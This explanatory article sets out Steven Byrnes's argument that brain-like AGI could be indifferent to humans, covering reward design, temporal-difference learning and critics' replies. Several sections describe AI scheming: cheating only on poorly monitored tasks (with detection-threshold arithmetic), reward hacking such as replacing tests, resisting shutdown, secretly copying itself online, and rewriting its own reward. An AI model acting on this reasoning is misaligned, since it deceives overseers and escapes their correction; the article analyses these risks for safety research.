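# Existential risk from brain-inspired artificial general intelligence

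## What brain-like AGI is and what the extinction argument assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do, including long projects that nobody has broken into steps for it. One proposed route to AGI is to use neuroscience to work out how the human brain learns and plans, then write software that does the same. Brain-like AGI is AGI that uses the brain's main learning and planning principles, whether its builders copied them from the brain or discovered them independently. Some researchers who expect this approach to succeed also argue that the resulting system could outthink people and not care about them at all, which could lead to human extinction.

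Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has worked out that argument in the most detail, in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen posts that he still revises. In the January 2026 version of the third post, *Two subsystems*, he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could come sooner or later. By superintelligent, he means able to work things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. He also thinks human extinction is likely on the present course.

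Byrnes doesn't draw an exact line between AGI and lesser AI. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), his summary of the latest revision, gives the example of an AI that could write a business plan, found the company and grow it over some years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, without any human help. People do such things with their brains, so software that ran the same algorithms well enough could do them too. On this view, a body is optional. If intelligence turned out to need a body or hormones, engineers could simulate them.

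### What the term leaves out

Whole brain emulation would scan one particular person's brain and simulate its wiring, including that person's memories and character. A brain-like AGI would instead start out knowing nothing and learn from its own experience, so its builders would need to understand the brain's learning rules but not what any given brain has learned. Byrnes considers this a far smaller job than understanding the brain as a whole. In *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished*, he compares the knowledge required to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which an engineer can do without being able to explain what each connection in the trained network contributes.

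Brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") chips have circuits that imitate neurons, and spiking networks are programs whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, as real neurons do. Both copy the brain's parts and signals, but they don't determine how a system learns or plans. A spiking network on a neuromorphic chip might only sort photographs, while a brain-like AGI might run on ordinary chips and represent everything with ordinary numbers rather than pulses.

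Brain-like AGI is harder to distinguish from large language models (LLMs), the basis of today's leading AI systems. Developers first train an LLM to predict text, then adjust it with further training. Byrnes classes the first stage as imitation learning, which turns observed human behaviour directly into the system's own behaviour. The model predicts the next word a person would write, then produces that word. He calls this “the magical transmutation of observations into behavior” and thinks nothing in biology resembles it. A person listening to a speech also predicts the next word, but doesn't say it as a result. What people say and do depends on what seems worthwhile to them, which they learn by a separate process. Brains also do continual learning, which is lasting learning that happens while the system is in use.

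The distinction between LLMs and brain-like AGI is partly a matter of degree. The later training of LLMs includes reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to favour actions and plans that led to reward, and brains also use a form of it. Byrnes holds that LLMs nonetheless owe their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation. If that stops being true of some future system, it could count as brain-like AGI, because the definition doesn't require its developers to have had neuroscience in mind.

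### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. It is mainly the cortex, but also includes the hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and some other regions. He thinks these parts start without knowledge. Their adjustable connections are random early in life, so their first outputs are useless (an animal might just twitch) and become useful as the animal learns during its lifetime. Many evolutionary psychologists would reject this view. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and holds the innate drives and reactions that the genome specifies.

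Hunger shows how the two work together. When the body runs short of food, an innate rule in the steering subsystem produces the sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and lowers sensitivity to pain. The rule contains nothing about refrigerators, sandwiches or money, because the cortex has to learn those concepts. So the cortex, which models the world, comes up with a plan such as making a sandwich. Circuits that have learned from earlier meals predict that this plan will lead to eating. Because the body is short of food, the steering subsystem responds to that prediction with a positive signal, so the plan persists and the person gets up to make the sandwich. After a large lunch, the same idea would draw a weak or negative signal and another would replace it.

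The predictive circuits in that story are needed because evolution could not wire an innate reaction directly to the concept "sandwich". No one can know in advance which neurons in a given cortex will end up representing sandwiches. Byrnes makes the same point about vision. Mice innately run when a dark shape expands overhead, which often means a bird of prey. The visual cortex may or may not learn to represent that pattern, and the genome cannot specify where. The detector therefore has to be elsewhere, and Byrnes points out that the brainstem has its own visual processor, the superior colliculus. He considers this apparent duplication good design because innate reactions need fixed detectors and learned concepts need flexible ones.

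To react to learned concepts, the brain must translate them into biologically relevant signals. In the series' fifth post, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes proposes that the striatum and neighbouring regions do this with a large set of predictors. Each learns to predict one such signal from whatever the cortex is currently representing. One predicts whether the person will soon eat, another whether a stress hormone will be needed, and another whether there will be goosebumps. The one that matters most for motivation predicts how good or bad the present course is overall.

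In Byrnes's account, all motives trace back to the steering subsystem. He argues that compassion and a sense of justice rest on innate drives just as hunger does, however much learning shapes their mature form. He supports this with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games. If programmers set its reward to zero at all times, he writes in the 2026 summary, it will produce random moves forever and won't develop a goal of its own.

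That is why "brain-like" need not mean "human-like in motive". A squirrel's cortex and a human's cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, yet one animal learns to bury nuts and the other to seek the respect of its peers, and Byrnes attributes most of the difference to what the steering subsystem rewards. Likewise, programmers can train a single learning algorithm to play chess or to play Go by changing the reward and the data. He sorts the drives that a designer could install into three categories:

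- Some may be necessary for intelligence to develop at all. Curiosity is his main candidate, perhaps along with an innate pull towards human speech and activity, without which a curious system might spend its existence studying the shapes of clouds.
- Others belong to the ordinary human set but look dispensable for intelligence. Hunger, disgust and fear of spiders go here, and so do the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and fairness. Byrnes's evidence is that some people with very unusual social instincts, high-functioning sociopaths among them, can still understand the world, do science and carry out elaborate plans.
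- The rest have no counterpart in any animal, for example a drive to raise the balance of a particular bank account.

A system could have the first category, lack the second entirely, have something from the third, and still be brain-like in the relevant sense. This shows only that such a system could have inhuman motives, not that it is likely to have them.

### Model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning

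Byrnes describes the brain's overall method as a variant of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have not yet invented. When he announced the finished series, he said that, where safety is concerned, brain-like AGI would have much in common with the "actor-critic" kind. Such a system has four main parts.

| Part | What it does | Where Byrnes places it in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what follows from a situation or action | Mainly the cortex |
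| Planner, or "actor" | Comes up with possible actions and plans | Mainly the cortex |
| Value function, or "critic" | Estimates how much reward a situation or plan will bring | The striatum |
| Reward function | Scores what happens | The hypothalamus and brainstem |

With a hungry person at a desk, one cycle would go as follows.

1. The planner produces a candidate, going to the kitchen to make a sandwich.
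2. The world model fills in the consequences: a short walk, some bread and cheese, and food in about ten minutes.
3. The value function scores that imagined future on the basis of past experience.
4. If the score is good enough, the person acts on the plan. If it isn't, the planner produces another candidate.
5. When the food arrives, the reward function scores the event, and the value function shifts towards what the outcome showed.

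Reward and value are easy to confuse. Lecture slides based on Sutton and Barto's textbook describe value as "hedonism with foresight" and illustrate the difference with a car too weak to drive straight up a hill. The car gets a reward of −1 at every moment until it reaches the top. Because the reward is the same everywhere on the slope, it can't be used to choose a direction. The value function, once learned, amounts to an estimate of how long the rest of the trip will take, which varies with the car's position. If the car must first roll backwards to gain speed, it can do so because rolling backwards has the better value.

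The usual method for learning such estimates is temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose book is the standard introduction to the field, regard it as the most central and novel idea in reinforcement learning. Its peculiarity is that the system updates one estimate from another estimate, without waiting for the final outcome. In its simplest form, as given by Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the rule is:

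V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and V(s) and V(s′) are their estimated values. The reward received between them is r. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the way that each update moves V(s) towards the target, r + γV(s′).

Suppose that "walking to the kitchen" has a value of 2 and "holding a sandwich" a value of 8. The walk brings no reward, so r = 0. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which exceeds the old estimate by 5.2. One tenth of that is 0.52, so the value of walking to the kitchen rises from 2 to 2.52. If nothing else changes, a second trip raises it to about 2.99, and after twenty trips it is about 6.6. The walk has become attractive in its own right, even though walking was never rewarded.

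Something close to the bracketed term seems to exist in the brain. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence?* recounts experiments by Wolfram Schultz's group, who recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that saw a visual cue and then got a treat. Once the monkeys had learned the connection, the burst of dopamine came with the cue instead of the treat. If the treat then failed to arrive, the neurons fired below their normal rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, two researchers at the Salk Institute, recognised that the bracketed term behaves the same way. It is zero when a fully expected treat arrives, positive when an unexpected cue signals a treat, and negative when an expected treat is missing. This is good evidence that brains compute something like a critic's error, but it has little bearing on whether the cortex starts out blank.

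Byrnes departs from the textbook formula, in which value approximates the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted. He suspects that the brain's version is closer to a prediction of the next reward, whenever it comes. On this account, the steering subsystem usually accepts the critic's current guess but sometimes overrides it with its own assessment, and the critic learns from the overrides. In the notation above, and leaving out the discount as he does, the target is r when there is an override and V(s′) when there is none. The walk to the kitchen would then have a target of 8, and one update would raise its value from 2 to 2.6. He cites everyday experience: a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20, as it would if value were a running sum. He doesn't think the difference matters much, and the two versions agree for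 a game like Go, where the only reward comes at the end.

More importantly, value can sustain behaviour while reward is absent. In Byrnes's example, a person who feels cold goes upstairs for a sweater. For thirty seconds nothing pleasant happens, but the person keeps climbing because the idea of the sweater has a high learned value. A system that can do this for thirty seconds might, with a better world model, do it for months. This reliance on value also means that designers would control such a system's motives only indirectly. They would write the reward function, but the value function would motivate the system at any given moment, and its contents would depend on what the system had experienced and understood.

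### From Hawkins to Byrnes

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, popularized the idea of building intelligent machines by copying the cortex. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he argued that the cortex is a memory system that constantly predicts its input, that all its regions use much the same method, and that engineers could build machines on that principle. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued that the cortex learns a model of the world but has no goals of its own, and that an "old brain" supplies the drives. He concluded that machines modelled on the cortex would not threaten humanity's existence.

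Byrnes credits Hawkins's writings with pushing him towards his own two-part picture of the brain, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it. He also drops the terms "old brain" and "new brain", which come from the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 1970s. That theory held that a mammalian cortex evolved on top of a reptilian core. As Byrnes notes, the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all the supposed layers half a billion years ago. He divides the brain according to which parts learn from scratch and makes no claim about which evolved first.

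Others were arriving at similar ideas. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes for organizing the neuroscience into two interacting systems. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific "cost functions", innate standards against which different parts of the cortex train. Byrnes first published the full series in 2022. The 2026 revision responds at length to the success of LLMs and gives new prominence to what he calls reward function design, the study of which reward functions would produce which motives.

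### The five premises

The argument that brain-like AGI could end humanity needs all of the following to be true.

1. Engineers can reproduce the brain's learning method in software.
2. The resulting system would match people and then exceed them, helped by the speed of computers, the ease of copying software and the room to run it at larger scale.
3. Its goals would by default be indifferent to people.
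4. Nobody would correct that fault in time.
5. The system could then kill humanity or permanently displace it.

"By default" in the third premise means unless someone solves technical alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the motives its designers intended. Byrnes treats this problem as open and doesn't claim that it is insoluble. "Indifferent" means that the system's goals give no weight to human survival, not that it is hostile to people.

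Some of the premises depend on others. All of them require reproducing the brain's learning method, because without it there is no such system to discuss. Indifference does not require superhuman ability. A brain-like system as intelligent as a mouse could be indifferent to people, though it would be a nuisance at worst. The failure to correct the fault depends on both indifference, which is the fault, and ability, since Byrnes's main reason for expecting correction to fail is the system's skill at planning. Programmers now train a system, watch what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change something and try again. He expects this to work well until a system can foresee the intervention and plan around it. The last premise requires a system that is both very capable and uncorrected, so any doubt about the earlier premises also applies to it.

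The probability that the whole argument holds is therefore the product of the probabilities of its five premises, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gave each premise 95% would put the conclusion at about 77%, and someone who gave each 80% would put it at about 33%. One improbable premise is enough to make the total low, so critics can accept most of the argument and still reject its conclusion. Those who think an AI would have only the goals its designers give it, or that it could come to share human values, dispute the premise about indifference. Those who expect brain-like AGI to arrive gradually, or in a world that already has other powerful AI, can accept that premise and still deny that the indifference would go uncorrected or that one such system could overpower everyone else.

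## The case that it would be indifferent to human life by default

Byrnes makes the case for indifference mainly in two essays, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever that serves its goals, and doesn't care whether anyone, including its own programmers, lives or dies.

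Byrnes grants that it would be strange to expect ruthless sociopathy from an object picked at random. A clod of earth isn't a ruthless sociopath, and neither are most people or today's LLMs. But an AI that could found a company and run it for years, unlike a clod of earth, would have to choose its actions well, because random actions would almost never add up to a thriving business. Byrnes thinks that whatever makes those choices good largely determines what the system will care about.

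### Imitation and reward as sources of competence

Byrnes knows of two answers that work in practice. One is imitation learning, which he credits with most of what LLMs can do. The other, which he calls consequentialism, is for the system to prefer some future outcomes to others and search for actions that bring about the ones it prefers. He uses the term for a way of making decisions, not for the ethical theory. Reinforcement learning and planning are both consequentialist in this sense, and a brain-like AGI would use both.

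*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates the role of imitation in LLMs with invented numbers. Suppose someone asks a model for a difficult proof. Before any training, the chance of a correct answer might be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Learning to predict human text might raise it to 0.1%, training on human ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. The last two stages turn a model that nearly always fails into a useful one, but together they multiply the chance of success by only 300. Learning from text multiplies it by 10⁴⁷, which is about 156 of the 164 total doublings. On this picture, later training mostly selects among behaviors the model has already learned from human writing.

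A language model that learns human skills from text also picks up human habits. In ordinary writing, a person who behaves kindly usually keeps doing so when circumstances change, and a model that copies the kindness tends to copy the consistency too. For this reason Byrnes thinks, like most alignment researchers, that the LLMs of 2025 were mostly not secretly plotting. He notes, however, that models sometimes respond to unfamiliar situations in ways no person would, and that much of their training text is fiction or raw data rather than a record of how people behave.

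Later training also changes the mix of behaviours. Human raters weed out rudeness and incoherence, but they can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that would stop once betrayal became worthwhile, so the proportion of each stays roughly the same. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success by any means, and Byrnes thinks it increases the share of behaviour that would turn into betrayal. He pointed to reports from heavy users that the "reasoning" models of the time lied and cheated more than their predecessors.

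A brain-like AGI would not start from human behaviour. People imitate each other only when they want to. Someone who sees an admired friend take up skateboarding may take it up too, but may avoid it if somebody they despise takes it up. So in a brain, reward can encourage or discourage imitation, as it can other behaviour. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes concludes that reward would have to build a brain-like system's whole pattern of behaviour from scratch.

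Byrnes thinks that building superintelligence out of LLMs instead would bring back the same danger. He doubts that a system that mainly imitates could go far beyond what people already know, whereas humanity went from the Stone Age to modern science with nobody to copy. He asks commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* to imagine sealing millions of LLMs in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to look for new sciences. The models would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, he expects that errors would accumulate until the work became nonsense. If they kept what turned out to work, their behaviour would be shaped increasingly by results and, over the centuries, less and less by human writing. So even if he is wrong about the limits of LLMs, he expects any version that overcame those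 limits to be ruthless as well.

Several commenters doubted that imitation and consequentialism are the only options. One suggested having a model think at great length and then training it on the best of its well-behaved output, or embedding LLMs inside conventional programs. Another thought developers could probably keep an LLM's character intact by continually training that character while the model learned. Byrnes answered that the first method would compound errors and that the embedded models would cope badly with entirely new fields of knowledge. He supposed that if another method existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a weak reason for ruling out discoveries over the coming decades. This gap in his argument weakens his claim about LLMs much more than his claim about brain-like AGI, which by definition gets its competence from reward.

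He has also said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained a model from a random start, with no imitation, by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the model wasn't ruthless. He would probably feel confused if a model still wasn't ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.

### Knowing what people do without wanting to do it

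A brain-like AGI would still learn a great deal about people, but Byrnes argues that this knowledge wouldn't make it care about them. He gives the example of an observer with no innate social drives who watches a man called Ahmed reach the front of a queue, get an ice cream and annoy nobody. The observer learns something about what Ahmed wants, that joining the queue is possible, and what happens to those who join. These are facts about what *is*, and they don't tell the observer what it *ought* to do. If it already likes ice cream, it may use them and get in line, but otherwise watching Ahmed gives it no reason to queue.

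Byrnes uses "is" and "ought" to make a point about motivation. A system can learn any number of facts, including facts about other minds, without acquiring a new desire. Hunters and soldiers, for example, often understand very well what their targets are thinking and use that understanding to kill them. Philosophers since David Hume have used the same two words to make a point about logic, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

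Most people would react to Ahmed differently. They might feel sorry for him if he looked sad, or laugh at him, or feel a slight urge to do what he was doing. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives. He thinks that because nearly everyone has such drives, people mistake them for something any intelligent being would learn by living among others. He thinks people make the same mistake when they hope an AI would become decent because decency usually benefits it. An AI without social drives that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will cooperate only in those.

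The Ahmed example shows that observation is not enough to produce concern for others. Something else in a brain-like system might still produce it, so the argument also needs an account of what designers would put into the reward function.

### Specification gaming

Byrnes claims that nobody knows what reward function to write into the source code of a future brain-like AGI to stop it from trying to kill everyone.

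One difficulty is specification gaming, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not want because the reward function did not capture what they meant. A program that learned to play *Tetris*, for instance, paused the game indefinitely so that it would never lose. A system rewarded when its software passes a set of tests might replace the tests with ones that always report success. Byrnes expects more capable systems to find more drastic solutions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he considers the harmless-sounding rule that it is good if a person is happy. A powerful planner would look for whatever made the person's happiness most probable, and the rule does not exclude drugging the person by force.

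Even careful designers might write the wrong rule if they don't separate what they want from how they expect to get it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with the steps they believe will achieve them. For example, a designer might reward a system for a company's bank balance because money usually lets the owners do what they want. The system would then value the balance even when the owners wanted to spend it.

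Instead of writing a rule for the reward, designers could collect many examples of good and bad behaviour, train a second model to tell them apart, and use its scores as the reward. LLM developers already do something similar with human ratings. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this works for LLMs because developers apply it gently, often with a penalty that keeps the LLM close to its original behaviour. When they push harder, the LLM finds nonsense that the second model scores highly, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. This is harmless because the LLM's abilities came from earlier training, and the extra training only degrades them. A brain-like AGI trained gently would be able to do very little, while strong training would produce a capable planner that looked for the second model's mistakes and could exploit them.

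One commenter was more hopeful about learned judges, noting that judging is often easier than doing, that spam filters work well in practice, and that developers can make the judge as intelligent as the system it judges. Byrnes answered that developers have improved spam filters by seeing them fail and fixing them, which doesn't help with a failure that nobody gets to correct. He also argued that a judge able to follow everything a superhuman planner was doing, and to object for the right reasons, would itself have to be an AGI with good motives. His reply is strongest for rare, catastrophic acts. It leaves open how far learned judges could teach a system ordinary good conduct.

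### Goal misgeneralisation

Even a perfect reward function wouldn't guarantee good goals. Like the person who climbs the stairs for a sweater, a brain-like system acts at any moment on its value function. Training brings the value function closer to the true reward in situations the system has met, but the two can diverge in new situations. This is called goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose a household robot earns reward for its residents' wellbeing, and while it is learning they happen to be happiest at home. Its value function may come to favour keeping them indoors. One day they decide to go travelling, and the robot hides their passports. They are miserable, the reward drops, and the value function shifts away from hiding passports. A system that keeps learning in use will correct many errors this way. Byrnes thinks LLM researchers overestimate the problem such errors pose because they are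 used to models that finish training before anyone uses them.

He makes two exceptions. The first is for actions that can't be undone. If the robot's plan includes rewriting its own reward function, or sending a copy of itself somewhere out of reach, the correction comes too late. The second is that a system may avoid the experience that would correct it, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug because they know that trying it would change what they want. A sufficiently thoughtful AI could protect a mistaken goal the same way.

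Continual learning adds a further difficulty. As the system learns, it acquires new concepts and thinks of new options. In Byrnes's view, even a system with good intentions might not have them later, because its picture of the world and its place in it would have changed.

### Instrumental convergence

A machine whose only goal was sorting socks seems harmless, but it could still be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different long-term goals to make the same means useful.

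In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the standard example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no built-in instinct for self-preservation, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve, and it also gives a machine reason to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference.

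*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of an AI in a laboratory that wants to write an excellent scientific paper. If it could secretly copy itself onto the internet, the copy could run experiments, hire ghostwriters and buy computing time on its behalf. Such a copy would be just as useful to an AI that wanted to win video games. Neither AI would have anything against people, but people could switch it off, and they control resources it could use. If its goals gave no weight to human survival, it would have reason enough to remove people if it had the power.

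The argument applies to goals about how the world turns out, especially in the distant future. A system that only wanted to follow a recipe correctly for the next ten minutes would have little reason to make a secret copy of itself. The danger of misplaced goals therefore depends partly on how far into the future they extend and on what other motives the system has.

### Why punishment may teach concealment

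Programmers could try to discourage theft, deceit and escape by punishing them. Byrnes doubts that this would work with what he calls a behaviourist reward, which depends only on outward behaviour and its results, not on what the system is thinking. Nearly every reward function in the research literature is of this kind. Such a reward may fail to discourage stealing because, in practice, it punishes only the thefts that somebody notices.

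Some simple arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose a system earns 10 when a task succeeds and loses 100 when its overseers catch it cheating. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Cheating raises the chance of success to 95%. If *p* is the probability that the overseers catch it, cheating earns

0.95 × 10 − 100*p* = 9.5 − 100*p*

This exceeds 6 whenever *p*, the chance of detection, is below 3.5%. Below that threshold, cheating is the better choice even though the penalty is ten times the prize. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.35%, and no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

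A system could do better still by choosing when to cheat. Say the overseers catch 20% of cheating overall, but on one task in ten they catch only 1%. The three policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Average earnings per task |
|---|---|
| Always cheat | 9.5 − 20 = −10.5 |
| Never cheat | 6 |
| Cheat only on the poorly watched tasks | 0.1 × 8.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.25 |

Reinforcement learning tends to favour whatever behaviour gets the most reward. In this case that is selective cheating, so the system also benefits from learning which tasks are poorly monitored. The advantage disappears if the system is bad at telling these tasks from well-monitored ones. If overseers catch more than 3.5% of its cheating on tasks it thinks are poorly monitored, it would have got more reward by staying honest.

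Byrnes argues, without such numbers, that if detection is imperfect, training reinforces "follow the rules" only some of the time but "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" every time. He expects the system's motivation to settle on the second rule because it fits the rewards. The system would then be scheming, or acting cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control. He says at the start of *Self-dialogue* (2025), a longer treatment of the same question, that he had long been unsure about this and that writing it persuaded him.

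Byrnes argues that punishing a system for sneaky behaviour need not make it dislike such behaviour in general, even if the overseers lay traps by offering fake opportunities to misbehave. He compares the system to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been punished each time. If a riot left the guards dead and the gate open, with a bus waiting to take everyone abroad, we would expect him to leave, because punishment taught him which escapes fail without removing his wish to be free. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone learns to inspect scones more carefully but still likes good ones. However, the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. The comparison holds for an AI only if it has already found undetected rule-breaking rewarding, so the argument depends heavily on how often that happens early in training.

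Byrnes also does not think that a preference for simple rules would solve the problem. "Never break the rules" is simpler than "never break them when someone might notice", but learning systems already learn exceptions like this. For example, programs that play *Pac-Man* learn to avoid the ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue.

The sharpest criticism concerned AI overseers. One commenter argued that they need only be good enough that the system in training couldn't exploit them systematically. He complained that Byrnes credited the hostile AI with flawless abilities while assuming that all the helpful ones would have weaknesses. In the example above, his standard amounts to keeping the chance of detection over 3.5% even where the system thinks detection least likely. Byrnes revised the essay in response and now accepts that AI overseers might keep a system of similar ability from moving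 very far towards scheming, but he maintains that it would still *want* to escape if it were certain of success. He compares it to a child who has enjoyed climbing a playground frame and sincerely wishes to go to space. It is easy to keep the child out of a rocket, but preventing the wish would require keeping him off every hill and climbing frame.

That distinction divides the dispute between two premises. The premise about indifference requires only that the system wants to escape and gives no weight to people. Whether overseers could discover that wish in time, or keep the system from acting on it, bears on the premise about correction.

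Byrnes hopes to use rewards that depend partly on what the system is thinking, as he believes some human drives do. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might also learn to fake the inner signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, because curiosity is a reward of this sort and he thinks it makes alignment harder.

### Whether reward must produce a ruthless planner

Byrnes says his basic argument for scheming isn't airtight. Reinforcement learning rarely finds the very best policy, especially in a setting as complicated as the real world, so a system won't necessarily adopt a ruthless strategy even if that strategy would earn more reward.

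One way the argument could fail is if the system plans only over short periods. The commenter who defended AI overseers also pointed out that every reward depends on what a system did over some limited period. If training covers a few hours at a time, grabbing power is rewarded only if it brings results within those hours. He thought Byrnes could justifiably conclude that scheming might happen, but not that current methods are doomed. Byrnes replied that the length of past training doesn't limit how far ahead a brain-like system can plan. His own ten-year-old had a career plan covering thirty years. He is right that a system with a rich model of the world can value outcomes much more distant than any it has experienced, but his example doesn't show that a given reward function would lead it to do so.

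High reward in training is also compatible with several different motives. AI safety researchers often treat systems that seek reward for its own sake as a central danger, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that similar motives are about as plausible, or more so, and carry different risks. A system could also do well without thinking about reward at all. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training would favour explicit reasoning about reward over behaviour that happens to earn it. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, even if it was very improbable at the start. A brain-like AGI would learn from extremely varied experience, so if the toy model applies, it supports Byrnes's view. But a system that didn't seek reward could just as well be ruthless in pursuing something else.

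A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* questioned whether planning leads to ruthlessness. He noted that a planner maximises its own estimate of value, which could attach to learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. A planner that searches hard enough will also find plans that look excellent only because its predictions are wrong. Any system that works in the real world must learn to distrust such plans, and he suggested that the same caution might make power grabs less attractive. This is a fair challenge to the idea that planning as such is ruthless, but the caution would mainly protect the system from misjudging how to get what it values. It would protect people only if the system's values already included something like loyalty to them, and Byrnes asks how designers would arrange that.

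Humans are the most familiar counterexample, since human brains run on reward and most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a solution probably exists, because evolution gave people social instincts, but he sees no reason to expect one to arise by accident. A critic in the same discussion doubted that evolution needed any special mechanism. He argued that people who only pretend to care about their friends tend to get found out, so natural selection favoured those who really did. AI developers could apply similar pressure with better tools, since they can watch everything a system does, run it through staged situations and inspect its internal workings.

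Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent can copy any behaviour that serves its goals, including honesty, and drop it when it no longer does. He acknowledged that this seems to predict that humans would be ruthless. He argued that they mostly aren't because evolution could not wire in a drive as abstract as "have many grandchildren", and because people plan too poorly to make ruthlessness work. He doesn't expect either limitation to hold back a superintelligence. He also pointed out that evolution tried out many reward functions over generations, whereas programmers normally write one and keep it. The critic's proposal would be stronger if developers began selecting reward functions according to the character of the systems they produced, though they would still have to distinguish real kindness from imitation.

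These exchanges support a weaker claim better than they support the one in Byrnes's title. The weaker claim is that reward and planning don't make a system care about people unless something in its reward function produces that concern. It doesn't follow that the system is certain to lie and plot at every opportunity. The premise about indifference needs only the weaker claim, but for the indifference to be lethal, the system must also have goals long-term enough to make taking power worthwhile.

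### Where Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for many years that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Byrnes agrees that this is where things are heading, but explains in *Foom & Doom 2* why he thinks the technical problem is more tractable than Yudkowsky does.

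Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution. Evolution selected for having descendants, but people now use contraception. Evolution produced drives, such as hunger and lust, and those drives shape what people want over a lifetime. Something can go wrong at either step, from selection to drives or from drives to desires. Byrnes expects only the second step with brain-like AGI, because programmers would write the drives themselves. A commenter objected that programmers would more likely have a computer learn the reward function from examples, which would restore the first step. Byrnes considers that approach doomed, so he is more hopeful only if developers avoid it.

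He also thinks a superintelligence could have other motives alongside goals about outcomes. It would need some goals about the future to accomplish anything ambitious, but it might also care about what happens along the way. An AI that wanted a certain person to *end up* with power might lock that person away somewhere safe, amass as much power as it could, and hand it over years later. An AI that wanted the person to *keep* power throughout would have to leave them in charge and would let them correct it.

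People disagree about whether such motives would last. One commenter argued that an AI with an aversion to committing murder itself might build a successor without that aversion, much as a person who hates touching insects is content to let someone else pick them up. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that someone who truly valued integrity would want their successors to have it too. Byrnes suggested that a desire for the world to keep some feature, such as human control, would carry over more easily because it isn't about the AI's own conduct. He concedes that training with behaviourist rewards would push a system towards caring only about results.

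Some commenters also said that Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky, who in their view never claimed that an AI could care only about the distant future. Byrnes was unconvinced but added a caveat to the essay.

Finally, he believes designers have more room for error in the values they give an AI. Those values would need to be almost exactly right if the AI had to use them to decide the fate of the universe forever. An AI might instead acquire power and hand it over to an institution, or to a long public deliberation about what the future should be. Byrnes admits that this could end in permanent dictatorship, but he thinks it might avoid extinction.

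Even so, Liron Shapira's August 2025 interview, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, gives Byrnes's overall probability of doom as 90%. Byrnes repeated the figure in early 2026, but said he was giving it only because he had to pick a number. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* defines the term as the probability that AI causes human extinction if progress continues, and contrasts his camp with a larger group of worried researchers whose estimates run from about 5% to 50%. He thinks most of that group expect future AI to resemble a more capable version of today's friendly LLMs. His 90% covers every way AI might cause extinction. For the five premises about brain-like AGI to yield 90% by themselves, they would have to average about 98% each.

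## The case that it would have only the goals its designers give it

Jeff Hawkins starts from nearly the same picture of the brain as Byrnes but finds it reassuring. In a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* on the existential risks of machine intelligence, he concludes that people who fear them argue "without any understanding of what intelligence is".

### Intelligence as a map

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and he compares this model to a map. People can use a map for good or ill, but "a map has no motivations on its own". He thinks the same is true of the neocortex, the thin folded sheet that forms most of the human cortex. He attributes hunger, lust and the fear of death to older parts of the brain, and argues that engineers don't need to copy those parts to build an intelligent machine.

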